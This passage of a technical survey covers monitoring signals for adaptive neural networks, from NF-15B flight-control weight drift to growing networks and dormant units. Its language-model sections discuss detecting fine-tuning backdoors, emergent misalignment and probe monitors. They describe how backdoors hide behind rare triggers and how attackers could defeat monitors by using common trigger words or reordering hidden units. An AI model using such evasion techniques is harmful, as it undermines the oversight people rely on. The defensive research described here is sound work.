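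Before each sweep, the pilot flew a series of rolls, turns and other manoeuvres. All the weights jumped when the failure began, and they moved again whenever a manoeuvre pushed the errors outside the dead zones. The weight on the current pitch error behaved best, with changes that matched the severity of the failure and mostly shrank over time. The weight on the accumulated pitch error kept moving, because the failure left an accumulated error that took time to return inside the dead zone. The weight on the angle of attack grew in some manoeuvres and shrank in others. With the larger failures, neither of these last two weights clearly settled.

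At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the network. The weights continued to change, and the weight on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but the higher loop gain left less margin against high-frequency oscillation. The response was starting to peak at about 15 radians per second (2.4 Hz). Bosworth warns that a further rise in gain could eventually make the airframe itself vibrate.

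During the fast part of the sweep, the aircraft could not keep up with the stick, and the network raised the gain to try to remove the resulting errors. It had no measurement of the stability margin it was reducing. Pilots do not normally fly such sweeps, but Bosworth notes that a gust or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision could have a similar effect. He suggests making the stability margin part of what the network learns from, or letting the reference model adapt so that the aircraft does not have to match an unrealistic target.

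### A small weight that spoiled the roll response

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) examines flights in which the left stabilator was locked at one of three angles. Once the aircraft had rebalanced itself, it should have responded to small stick movements the same way at all three angles. But the network ended up with different weights from flight to flight. Two of the six formation flights with adaptation had a distorted roll response, and one pilot's ratings of 7 came from these two.

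The engineers put the final weights from one of these flights into a model and changed them one at a time. The main cause of the problem was a weight of 0.33 that fed the roll command into the pitch correction. Four of the nine weights they listed were larger, including one of 3.21, so an alarm based on size would have flagged the wrong weight.

Setting the weight responsible to zero made the roll response normal again but allowed more unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. Moving one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 worked better and had no apparent drawback. The dead zone, which had prevented drift, had also prevented the network from making this correction, because the roll errors stayed inside it even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll.

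The way the pilots flew may have contributed. They had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to compensate for the locked surface, so pitch and roll varied together. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this could affect how the weights adjust. As in the two-weight example, a network has trouble separating the effects of inputs that always vary together.

In these flights, too, the weight on the pitch command generally reached its limit of −0.5. But this time pitch control had improved, and the engineers thought a looser limit might have improved it further. An alarm triggered by this limit could therefore mean either that the network was using up its stability margin or that the limit was restricting a useful correction.

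### The revised network

Burken and colleagues trace the oscillations to the weight on the controller's error correction. Signals took four or five time steps, about 0.05 seconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer. The delay caused tracking errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation increased the error, which made the weight grow faster. This cycle could continue even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

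The revised network no longer used that input. It also replaced the separate dead zone for each weight with a single one per axis. Under the old arrangement, one roll dead zone had blocked almost all of its signal while another let almost everything through, so the weights did not adapt together. The new dead zone for roll was 2 degrees per second. The engineers also added weight decay and slowed learning when the inputs were large:

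effective gain = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

B is the list of inputs, and R is a matrix of constants that sets how much each input counts. With a single input of 3 and R equal to 1, the network learns at a tenth of its normal rate.

With a locked stabilator, the largest roll error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7 with the revised one. The average pilot rating for precise formation flying improved to 3 with the revised network, which was also better than without a network. The engineers made all the changes together, so the flights do not show how much each one contributed.

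The changes did not stop drift entirely. The revised version produced the growing yaw command in the simulator tests of a healthy aircraft. Larson and colleagues report that four of its yaw weights kept growing throughout each test but stayed far below 1, so they would have set off an alarm for steady growth but not one for size. NASA accepted the result, which was reasonable for short tests, but the tests do not show how large the weights would become on a long flight.

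### Equal distances, unequal effects

The two-weight network shows why the distance the weights move is a poor measure of harm. Both inputs and both reference weights are 1, so the output is 2. Changing the weights to 2 and 2 or to 2 and 0 moves them the same distance, 1.41, but the first change raises the output to 4 and the second leaves it at 2. Large networks have many such harmless directions. For example, the weights leading into a unit that has stopped responding can often move without any effect.

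A curvature-weighted distance corrects for this:

d² = (w − r)ᵀ H (w − r)

The matrix H describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the reference. When the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the entry in row i and column j of H is the average of xᵢ times xⱼ. In the example all four entries are 1, and the formula becomes

d² = (change in w₁ + change in w₂)²

For weights of 2 and 2, d is 2, and for weights of 2 and 0, d is 0, which exactly matches the change in the output in both cases. In a deep network the formula is only an approximation, and it holds for small movements around weights that have already settled.

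H is also far too large to store for a big model. With 7 billion weights, it would have about 49 billion billion entries. A common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which measures how much each weight matters on its own. In the example, the diagonal gives the same distance for both sets of weights, so the correction is lost.

The measure also depends on the inputs used to calculate H. When both inputs are 1, weights of 2 and 0 give the same output as weights of 1 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, however, the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 1.5. If a change in the weights affects the output only for rare inputs, a distance calculated from ordinary data will be close to zero.

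### Weight differences in language models

Some attacks on language models rely on rare inputs of this kind. Someone who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on new data, can plant a backdoor: a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Engineers who have a trusted copy from before the fine-tuning can look for the backdoor in the weights instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the starting point, a simple subtraction for each matrix of weights:

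ΔW = W − W_ref

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turns this difference into a run-time monitor. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer modifies. Each layer has two matrices whose outputs are added to this list. For each matrix, the method uses singular value decomposition to find the 20 directions in which fine-tuning changed its output most. A 32-layer model has 1,280 such directions.

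While the model runs, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor stores the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

False alarms therefore become rarer with time. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 inputs, although the rate can be much lower in practice.

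Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, using nine combinations of training method and trigger type. It flagged every triggered conversation in six combinations, and 99.8 and 93.3 per cent in two others. In the ninth it caught only 67 per cent, and 27 per cent before the model had started to answer. They attribute the low rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. Detection was much better with other trigger words. An attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing a common trigger word.

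The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations was between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. That is low for an experiment, but a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would get 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms. If only ten conversations a day contained the trigger, nearly every alarm would be false.

The monitor was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject. It flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of conversations about that subject, depending on the model. It also works best when it can compare the fine-tuned weights with the original model's. With the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

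Later work tries to identify the backdoor before the model goes into use. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, convert the main directions of change in the weights into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best weight-based method put a revealing word among its first ten for 11 of 12 backdoored versions of a small language model. They had to know the word in advance to score this, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it among many unrelated ones.

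They also compared methods that look at the model's outputs or activations on ordinary text. These worked well on simple backdoors, but failed when training had penalised the model for showing any trace of the backdoor on inputs without the trigger. This training had little effect on the weight-based methods, but an attacker could defeat them by reordering the model's hidden units, which changes the weights a great deal without changing what the model does. None of the methods resisted both attacks.

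Another of their tests shows how easily such a method can appear to work. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as high in the control model as in the backdoored one. The method had detected that the model had learned to respond to certain words, which ordinary fine-tuning also teaches.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes similar limits in other methods. One of them, TRACE, needed examples of backdoored updates for comparison, and with them it scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another flags any low-rank edit, which is a change to the weights confined to a few directions. That includes much harmless fine-tuning, because developers often train a small low-rank addition, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original weights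 unchanged to save computing power.

A more ambitious aim is to have a model explain the difference in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) defines the task as answering any question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. Its tests use differences simple enough to describe in the answer to a single question.

### Sudden turns during training

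Engineers can also track the direction of the weights during training. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this misalignment could appear abruptly, and that the weights of a small adapter changed direction sharply at the same time. If the two changes reliably happened together, a sharp turn in the weights could serve as an alarm.

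Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested the idea on a language model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Their measure takes the adapter's weights v at step t and compares the path back to an earlier point with the path on to a later one:

turn = cosine similarity of (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

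A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. The team measured behaviour by asking the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and having another language model grade the answers.

The measure rose sharply at step 200 of the first round of training, but the rise did not match the change in behaviour. In the later rounds, the measure had no such spike and went up and down repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that it may carry little information about behaviour. A weakness of their comparison is that the spike occurred in an adapter with a single direction, while the behaviour scores they cite for it are labelled as coming from a larger adapter.

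The first measurements of behaviour were misleading because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. When the team made the answers similar in length, the model could become misaligned again. Engineers who had used the first results to calibrate a weight alarm would have been misled by the difference in length.

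### Shifts along known traits

A monitor can instead look for movement towards a particular undesirable trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) explains how to find the direction for a trait, known as a persona vector. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and record its activations during both sets of answers:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

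After fine-tuning, engineers can run the old and new models on the same prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved along the persona vector for a trait. Suppose the average activation has moved 3 units in one direction and 4 in another at right angles to it, a total distance of 5. If the persona vector points in the first direction, the model has moved 3 units towards the trait. If the vector is at right angles to both directions, the model has not moved towards the trait at all.

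*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which persona vectors predicted the personality changes produced by narrow fine-tuning. Adding activation along a harmful persona vector made a model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. This shows that the direction affects what the model does, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a preventive use, in which developers add the vector during fine-tuning so that the model can fit the new data without shifting its own weights towards the trait.

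The approach needs directions that remain valid as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining still influenced the finished model in the expected way, so a monitor might be able to use the same vector through several rounds of retraining. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning move models towards a shared direction of general misalignment. If so, a monitor could use a single vector to detect several kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

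The choice of prompts also affects what a monitor can detect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test prompts, so a monitor may detect some of the change without knowing which questions will bring out the harmful behaviour. A backdoor is harder to find this way, because the activations may shift only when the trigger is present. Persona vectors also cover only the traits engineers have thought to look for, whereas the directions in *Watch the Weights* come from the fine-tuning itself.

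## Node count: networks that grow, and units that stop working

In a network that can add or remove nodes, a rising node count can show that the data contain something the existing nodes could not represent. Recording the count takes almost no computation, but engineers need to know the rule that adds nodes to interpret it. A related signal in networks of fixed size is the number of units that still contribute to the output.

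### How the Dynamic Cell Structure grows

Bruske and Sommer, in *Dynamic Cell Structures*, describe the algorithm behind the learning network in the first F-15 design:

1. The network starts with two nodes, placed at two of the data points and joined by a link of strength 1.
2. For each input, the algorithm finds the two nearest nodes and renews the link between them. It multiplies the other links by a forgetting constant slightly below 1 and deletes any that become too weak.
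3. The nearest node and its linked neighbours move slightly towards the input.
4. The algorithm adds the squared error to a running total for the nearest node.
5. After a set number of inputs, it inserts a new node between the node with the largest total and whichever of that node's linked neighbours has the largest total.

Suppose a node has accumulated an error of 12, and its two linked neighbours have 8 and 3. The algorithm inserts the new node between the nodes with 12 and 8 and transfers part of each one's error to it. It also replaces the link between those two nodes with links from each of them to the new node.

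The choice of error measure determines where the network grows. New nodes go where existing nodes cover the inputs poorly if the accumulated error measures distance from inputs to nodes, or where predictions are worst if it measures wrong answers. Fritzke's *Supervised Learning with Growing Cell Structures* reports that, in a classifier, using wrong answers places new nodes near the borders between classes instead of where data are most common. Jorgensen's *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing* describes a NASA program that also inserted nodes based on accumulated error.

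With a forgetting constant of 0.99 and a deletion threshold of 0.1, the network deletes a link after 230 inputs that do not renew it, which takes less than 12 seconds at 20 inputs a second. In Bruske and Sommer's version, the output blends the values of the nearest node and its linked neighbours, so losing a link can change the output even though the node count stays the same.

The original algorithm adds nodes on a schedule until a stopping rule ends the training, without testing whether each new node is necessary. In one demonstration with 2,000 data points, the network started with 2 nodes and had 11 after nine passes through the data and 33 after 31 passes. The error fell to 3 per cent of what it had been with three nodes, but the node count rose by one per pass throughout, so it indicated only the number of passes completed.

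### Adding nodes only when needed

Node count is more informative when growth depends on the data. Resource-allocating networks, which John Platt introduced in 1991, add a node only when an input is far from the existing nodes and the network predicts it badly. An extended version, EMRAN, which Napolitano and colleagues tested in F-15 simulations, also requires the average error over a recent window to be large.

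Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for the latest error, 0.5 for the root-mean-square error over the last four inputs and 0.4 for the distance to the nearest node. The nearest node is at (0.5, 0.7) and the new input is at (0.8, 0.3). The network predicts 1.2, but the measured value is 2.0.

- The latest error is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, which exceeds 0.6.
- The last four errors are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Their root mean square is 0.59, which exceeds 0.5.
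- The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, which exceeds 0.4.

The network therefore adds a node at the new input. In the usual form of the rule, the node's weight equals the error, and its contribution fades with distance:

contribution = 0.8 × exp(−distance² / width²)

The new node adds 0.8 at its centre, which corrects the prediction there to 2.0. With a width of 0.25, it adds only about 0.015 at the nearest old node, so the correction hardly affects what the network has learned there.

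If the three previous errors had each been 0.1, the root mean square would have been 0.41, and the network would not have added a node. Averaging recent errors in this way keeps a single bad sensor reading from adding a node. EMRAN would instead have adjusted only the parameters of the nodes that responded most strongly, which takes less computation than updating the whole network.

In Napolitano's simulations, EMRAN had the smallest tracking errors in roll and pitch, while a network of fixed size did best in yaw. EMRAN also coped with a right stabilator locked at 8 degrees, but the sigma-pi network did not. The team ran a simple linear network alongside EMRAN to avoid unnecessary computation where the aircraft's behaviour was close to linear.

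In *RBF learning in a non-stationary environment* (Hamker, 2001), every node stores a long-term average of its error and an insertion threshold. If adding a node does not reduce the error enough, the algorithm raises the threshold in that part of the network.

Suppose the threshold starts at zero and the error stays at 0.39 however many nodes the network adds. With the settings from Hamker's first experiment, three failed insertions raise the threshold to about 0.20, then 0.30, then 0.36. The network can add another node only if the error exceeds the threshold by 10%, so growth stops there. If the error later changes, the threshold falls and growth can resume.

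### Reading the growth curve

Hamker tested this network on artificial data in which shapes on a flat surface appeared, disappeared and changed class. The test had six stages of 20,000 inputs each. The results support some common interpretations of a growth curve but contradict others.

A node count that levels off suggests that the nodes have covered the data, but the error can still be high. In the first stage, two classes occupied the same circular area, so no number of nodes could separate them, and the error there remained high after the count levelled off. Engineers therefore need to check the error before they treat a flat curve as a sign of successful learning.

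The insertion schedule can also flatten the curve. Hamker's network can add a node only once every 10n inputs, where n is its current node count, so opportunities become rarer as it grows. If it had added a node at every opportunity, it would have had about 63 nodes after 20,000 inputs. The plotted counts never exceed 30, so the schedule alone does not explain why growth stopped.

Hamker identifies permanent growth as a major drawback of earlier networks of this kind. Steady growth can come from noise, because noisy data give different answers for similar inputs, much as overlapping classes do. It could also come from a slowly changing environment or a threshold that is too tight, though these two explanations rest on engineering judgement. If the noise in the measurements has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 5 per cent of errors exceed a threshold of 0.6 by chance, but about 32 per cent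 exceed a threshold of 0.3.

A minimum distance between nodes eventually limits this growth, but the limit can be too high to help. With four inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a minimum distance of 0.1, there is room for at least 10,000 nodes.

Sudden growth in the number of nodes suggests new conditions, and Hamker's network added nodes when new shapes appeared. But when one shape returned after 20,000 inputs without it, the error did not rise, because the old nodes still represented that shape. A monitor that relied on node count could miss a return to familiar conditions, even if those conditions were dangerous.

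A network that deletes many nodes may be forgetting what it learned. Hamker warns that deleting idle nodes would make the network repeat old errors when earlier conditions returned. The algorithm avoids this by ageing only the links of the node nearest the current input, so nodes in regions without data keep their links. But a network may also delete many nodes because they are redundant. In the fifth stage, the network added nodes when an area changed class, then deleted most of them because they all represented the same class. Engineers can distinguish forgetting from the removal of redundant nodes by testing the network on stored examples from earlier conditions.

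The absolute number of nodes means little unless the network's settings are also known. Hamker reports that on a second data set, of photographs of paper and cardboard under different lighting, networks with more conservative settings performed convincingly with less than half as many nodes.

None of this shows how the curve would behave on an aircraft. Liu and colleagues monitored the F-15's Dynamic Cell Structure with Lyapunov-like functions but published no node counts.

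### Where the new nodes are

Engineers can also examine the region that each node covers. Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, warn that a network that adds nodes can develop into many configurations, some of which could give poor or wrong answers. Their method describes each node with an if-then rule. In a network trained on simulated F-15 data, one rule covered speeds from Mach 0.739 to 0.774 and altitudes from about 20,270 to 21,230 feet, and gave the range of derivatives the network had learned there.

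Such rules can reveal a node in an impossible position. For example, if engineers initialise the first two nodes at zero, the network may accept speeds and altitudes outside the permitted range, even though a node count of two would look normal.

The rules simplify the network, however, and on a standard set of flower measurements they matched its classifications only 82 per cent of the time. The method produces one rule per node, so a network takes longer to inspect as it grows.

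### Memory, deadlines and caps

Growth can be dangerous even when every new node improves the predictions, because a larger network takes more time and memory. Bruske and Sommer calculate that the time to process one input grows in proportion to the number of nodes if the algorithm updates only the links around the nearest node. Memory use can grow faster, because every pair of nodes may need a link. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 possible links, and one of 1,000 nodes has 499,500.

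The F-15's Dynamic Cell Structure trained on blocks of data and went through each block several times. Suppose a block has 10 samples, the network goes through it five times, and each node takes 5 microseconds per sample. With 100 nodes, the update takes 25 milliseconds. With 200 nodes, it takes 50 milliseconds, which is all the time available if the system must update 20 times a second, so one more node would make it miss the deadline.

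A correct adjustment can still destabilise an aircraft if it arrives late, as the signal delays in the second F-15 design showed. Mackall and colleagues therefore asked engineers to test memory use and worst-case timing, and to confirm that an overloaded system either performs adequately or degrades gracefully. For a growing network, the worst case is the largest size it can reach, so a timing test on a newly started network would underestimate the worst-case time.

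The usual protection is a cap on node count. Mackall and colleagues note that the F-15's Dynamic Cell Structure did not allocate additional memory while running. Such a program must reserve space for its nodes in advance, which in practice limits how many it can have. In the example above, a cap of 150 nodes would limit the update to 37.5 milliseconds and leave a quarter of the available time unused.

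A suitable cap is hard to choose because, as Hamker points out, engineers cannot know in advance how many nodes a changing environment will require. A network that reaches its cap can still adjust its existing nodes, but it can no longer add nodes where conditions are new. It may lose what old nodes represented if it moves them to cover the new conditions, and it may discard what it learned about rare conditions if it removes the least useful nodes to make room.

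A network that has used all its nodes to fit noise in ordinary flight has none left when a control surface fails. A flat node count at the cap shows only that the network has run out of nodes. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm well before the network reaches the cap, while engineers can still find out why it is growing.

### Inactive units and effective rank

Most modern networks have a fixed number of units, but some units can stop contributing. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever a unit's weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so gradient descent cannot change its incoming weights. The unit then stays dead unless changes in earlier layers make the sum positive for some input.

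A unit can also be nearly inactive. Sokar and colleagues, who studied such units in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), compare each unit's average activation with the average for its layer:

activity score = unit's average absolute activation / layer's average absolute activation

If four units have average activations of 2.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1.00, and the last unit's score is 0.02. Engineers can count a unit as dormant when its score falls below a chosen threshold.

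This count misses redundant units. If two units always give the same output, both are active, but the second adds no information. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the outputs of a layer really use. Engineers record the outputs for many inputs in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure the strength of each direction. They then divide each value by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

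effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give about 1.2, even if all four units are active.

Both measures depend on the inputs. A unit that is inactive in ordinary flight may respond to damage, just as an idle node in Hamker's network preserved what the network had learned about a shape that had disappeared. Engineers should therefore compute both measures on a fixed, varied set of inputs. Otherwise, a run of similar inputs could lower the effective rank without any change in the network.

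### Loss of plasticity

Inactive units can leave a network unable to keep learning. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of tasks, keeping the weights from one task to the next. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

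They also trained networks on handwritten digits, rearranging the pixels differently for each task. As learning got worse, the share of dead units rose, the effective rank fell and the average size of the weights grew. They also repeatedly changed the friction between a simulated four-legged robot's feet and the ground. A standard learning method did well at first but got worse as the changes continued.

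Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a small fraction of the least useful units with new ones. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so they do not disturb the output at first, and the algorithm protects them from replacement until they have had time to learn. This preserved the network's ability to learn, which is good evidence that adding new units helps. The result does not show that a count of dead units can predict when learning will fail, because the three warning signs changed together.

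Other experiments suggest that counting inactive units can fail to detect a loss of plasticity. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that networks often lost plasticity without having saturated units, whose outputs are stuck at an extreme such as zero. They linked the loss more closely to changes in the curvature of the error surface. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that curvature collapses before the network fails to learn. At the start of a new task, the error surface has become flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. Curvature is a more promising early warning than the number of inactive units, but it is much harder to calculate.

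*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to monitor both activity and rank. It identifies two traps that gradient descent cannot easily escape: units frozen by saturation, and groups of units that duplicate one another. Counting inactive units can reveal the first, and measuring effective rank can reveal the second. But the paper also finds that low-rank representations can help a network generalise when conditions do not change. A fall in rank may therefore be part of successful learning, so triggering an alarm at every fall would often produce false alarms.

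Engineers could measure plasticity more directly by copying the network, training the copy briefly on a small new task and comparing its progress with that of a newly initialised network of the same design. If the copy learns much more slowly, the network has lost plasticity, regardless of its activity scores and effective rank. Using a copy leaves the network in use unchanged, but the check takes extra computation, and one small task may not represent the next change the network has to adapt to.

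## Combining signals and deciding what to do

Each of the five signals can change for good reasons as well as bad ones, so comparing them helps narrow down the cause. The right response also depends on how likely the alarm is to be false and on what the system would lose without its network.

### Patterns across the five signals

Most combinations of signals have more than one plausible explanation, so the last column of the table gives a check that helps to tell them apart.

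| Pattern | Likely explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Error jumps, output and weights move, then all three settle | Damage or another real change that the network has learned to handle | Stability margin with the new weights |
| Error falls while weights keep moving | Useful refinement, sensor noise, or inputs that vary too little | Old and new weights compared on varied stored inputs |
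| Error stays low while output keeps growing | Worsening damage that the network is masking, or weight drift | Remaining travel of the control surfaces |
| Error stays high while weights barely move | Dead zone, weight limit, local minimum or lost plasticity | Whether a copy of the network can learn a small new task |
| Error, output and weights swing ever more widely | Learning gain too high, or a delay in the control loop | Whether the swings shrink when learning stops |
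| Error stays high while node count keeps rising | Noise, overlapping classes or constantly changing conditions | Whether new nodes reduce the error |
| Training settles while error on trusted data rises | Wrong training targets, perhaps from a faulty sensor | A second sensor or fresh labels |
| All five signals stay quiet | A healthy system, or one that has settled on a wrong answer | An independent reference |

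The order in which signals change also helps identify the cause. A faulty network command changes the output before the tracking error, whereas damage changes the error first. But if the two changes come 0.03 seconds apart, a monitor that checks 20 times a second may record both in the same frame.

For a classifier, rising error may mean that the relationship between inputs and answers has changed. As Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025) point out, it may also mean that the inputs include classes missing from the training data. Retraining on recent labels can fix the first problem, but the second requires the network to learn a new class. A measure of how unfamiliar the inputs are can help engineers tell which problem they have.

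### The F-15 novelty detector

Liu and colleagues built a novelty detector for the data entering the F-15's Dynamic Cell Structure. Engineers cannot list every possible failure in advance, so the detector learns only from normal flight. It uses support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data and treats points outside it as novel.

A plain sphere fits most flight data badly. The method therefore replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity, K, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

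K(x, y) = exp(−distance² / s²)

The constant s sets how quickly similarity fades. The squared distance of a new point z from the sphere's centre is then

score = 1 − 2 Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each x is a stored point, and the α values are weights that add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero, so the detector needs to keep only the few points that define the boundary.

For example, two stored points at 0 and 1, with equal weights and s = 1, both score 0.32, which sets the boundary. A new point at 0.5 scores 0.13 and counts as normal, while a point at 2 scores 1.30 and counts as novel. Points at 3 and 10 score 1.67 and 1.68, so the score hardly separates very abnormal data from extremely abnormal data.

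The team fitted the boundary around 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, then tested it on the two failures they also used for the stability monitors. In both runs, the highest novelty scores came after the failure at frame 100. When the right aileron lost half its surface, many points fell outside the boundary, further out than those from the locked stabilator. The team published no false-alarm rate. Forty seconds of flight covers few of the conditions an aircraft normally meets, so a healthy F-15 at an unfamiliar speed or altitude might also be flagged as novel. Engineers can move the boundary outwards to prevent such alarms, but the detector then misses more real abnormalities.

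A single novel point could come from a gust, so *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* also considers how long the novelty lasts. Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 1, and an alarm requires novelty above 0.5 for 20 frames or above 0.9 for 4 frames. At 20 frames a second, a disturbance with novelty 0.7 that lasts a quarter of a second raises no alarm. A lasting failure with novelty 0.7 raises one after a second, and one with novelty 0.95 raises it after a fifth of a second.

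Holding data back from the network until the detector can classify them delays learning just when a damaged aircraft needs it. The paper argues for monitoring on several time scales, with an immediate check for extreme values and a slower one for lasting changes.

Fitting the boundary was originally too slow to use in flight, because the computation grew with the cube of the number of points, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, divided the problem into parts and combined the results, which cut the growth to n^1.5 log n. For 800 points, n³ is 512 million and n^1.5 log n is about 150,000, although constant factors also affect the saving.

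### Activation patterns inside the network

A monitor can also look for novelty inside the network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which ReLU units in a layer near the output were on or off for each correctly classified training image. During use, the monitor compares the current pattern with the stored patterns for the class the network has chosen. It raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a permitted number of units.

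On handwritten digits, a monitor that required an exact match flagged 7.66 per cent of images, and the network had misclassified 10.7 per cent of those. Allowing two differences made the warnings more reliable but much rarer. The monitor then flagged 0.6 per cent of images, of which 31.7 per cent were misclassified. The network misclassified 1.19 per cent of all images, so the monitor caught about 69 per cent of the mistakes when it required an exact match and about 16 per cent when it allowed two differences.

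Later monitors also use the size of the activations. *RangeAD* (2026) sets a normal range for activations from quantiles of their values on clean data, for example excluding the most extreme 1 per cent. *TERMon* (2026), designed for small embedded computers, combines two simple measurements of the input, three of the activations and three of the output. These include the share of units that output zero and the gap between the two most likely answers.

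All these monitors need a reference for normal activations, and learning can make that reference obsolete. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, let the monitor adapt together with the network. It groups the activations for each class into clusters and measures how far a new activation p lies from a cluster's centre c:

distance = the largest value of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ across all units

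Here r is the cluster's radius for each unit. With a centre of (2, 5), radii of (1, 2) and an activation of (2.5, 8), the two values are 0.5 and 1.5, and the distance is the larger, 1.5. This exceeds the initial limit of 1, so the monitor asks a person for the right label. The system uses these labels to adjust the monitor, retrain the network or add a new class. The method needs someone available to answer in real time, which would rule it out for many control systems.

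In language models, the usual activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to detect something specific, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully complement classifiers that use only text, but still perform worse when the kind of input changes.

Monitors can also stop working when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes usually survive quantisation, which stores weights with less precision, but often fail after fine-tuning. The model usually still represents what the probe is meant to detect, but in a different direction from the one the probe reads. Realigning the activations without labels sometimes fixes this. The paper recommends rechecking the monitors after any change to the weights.

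*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ordinary probes became less reliable after fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests. Probes that described activations relative to fixed reference examples degraded less, dropping on average between 0.1 and 1.2 points on a model with 7 billion weights and under 5 points on one with 3 billion.

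A probe can also keep ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones while its alarm threshold becomes wrong. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. About 0.13 per cent of harmless prompts then cause false alarms. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the ranking stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.62 per cent. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this failure after harmless updates to real models. Checking the ranking missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changed activations detected most of them but also raised an alarm for about half of the harmless ones. The best method was to estimate the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold, using trusted harmless prompts.

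### One confidence score from several monitors

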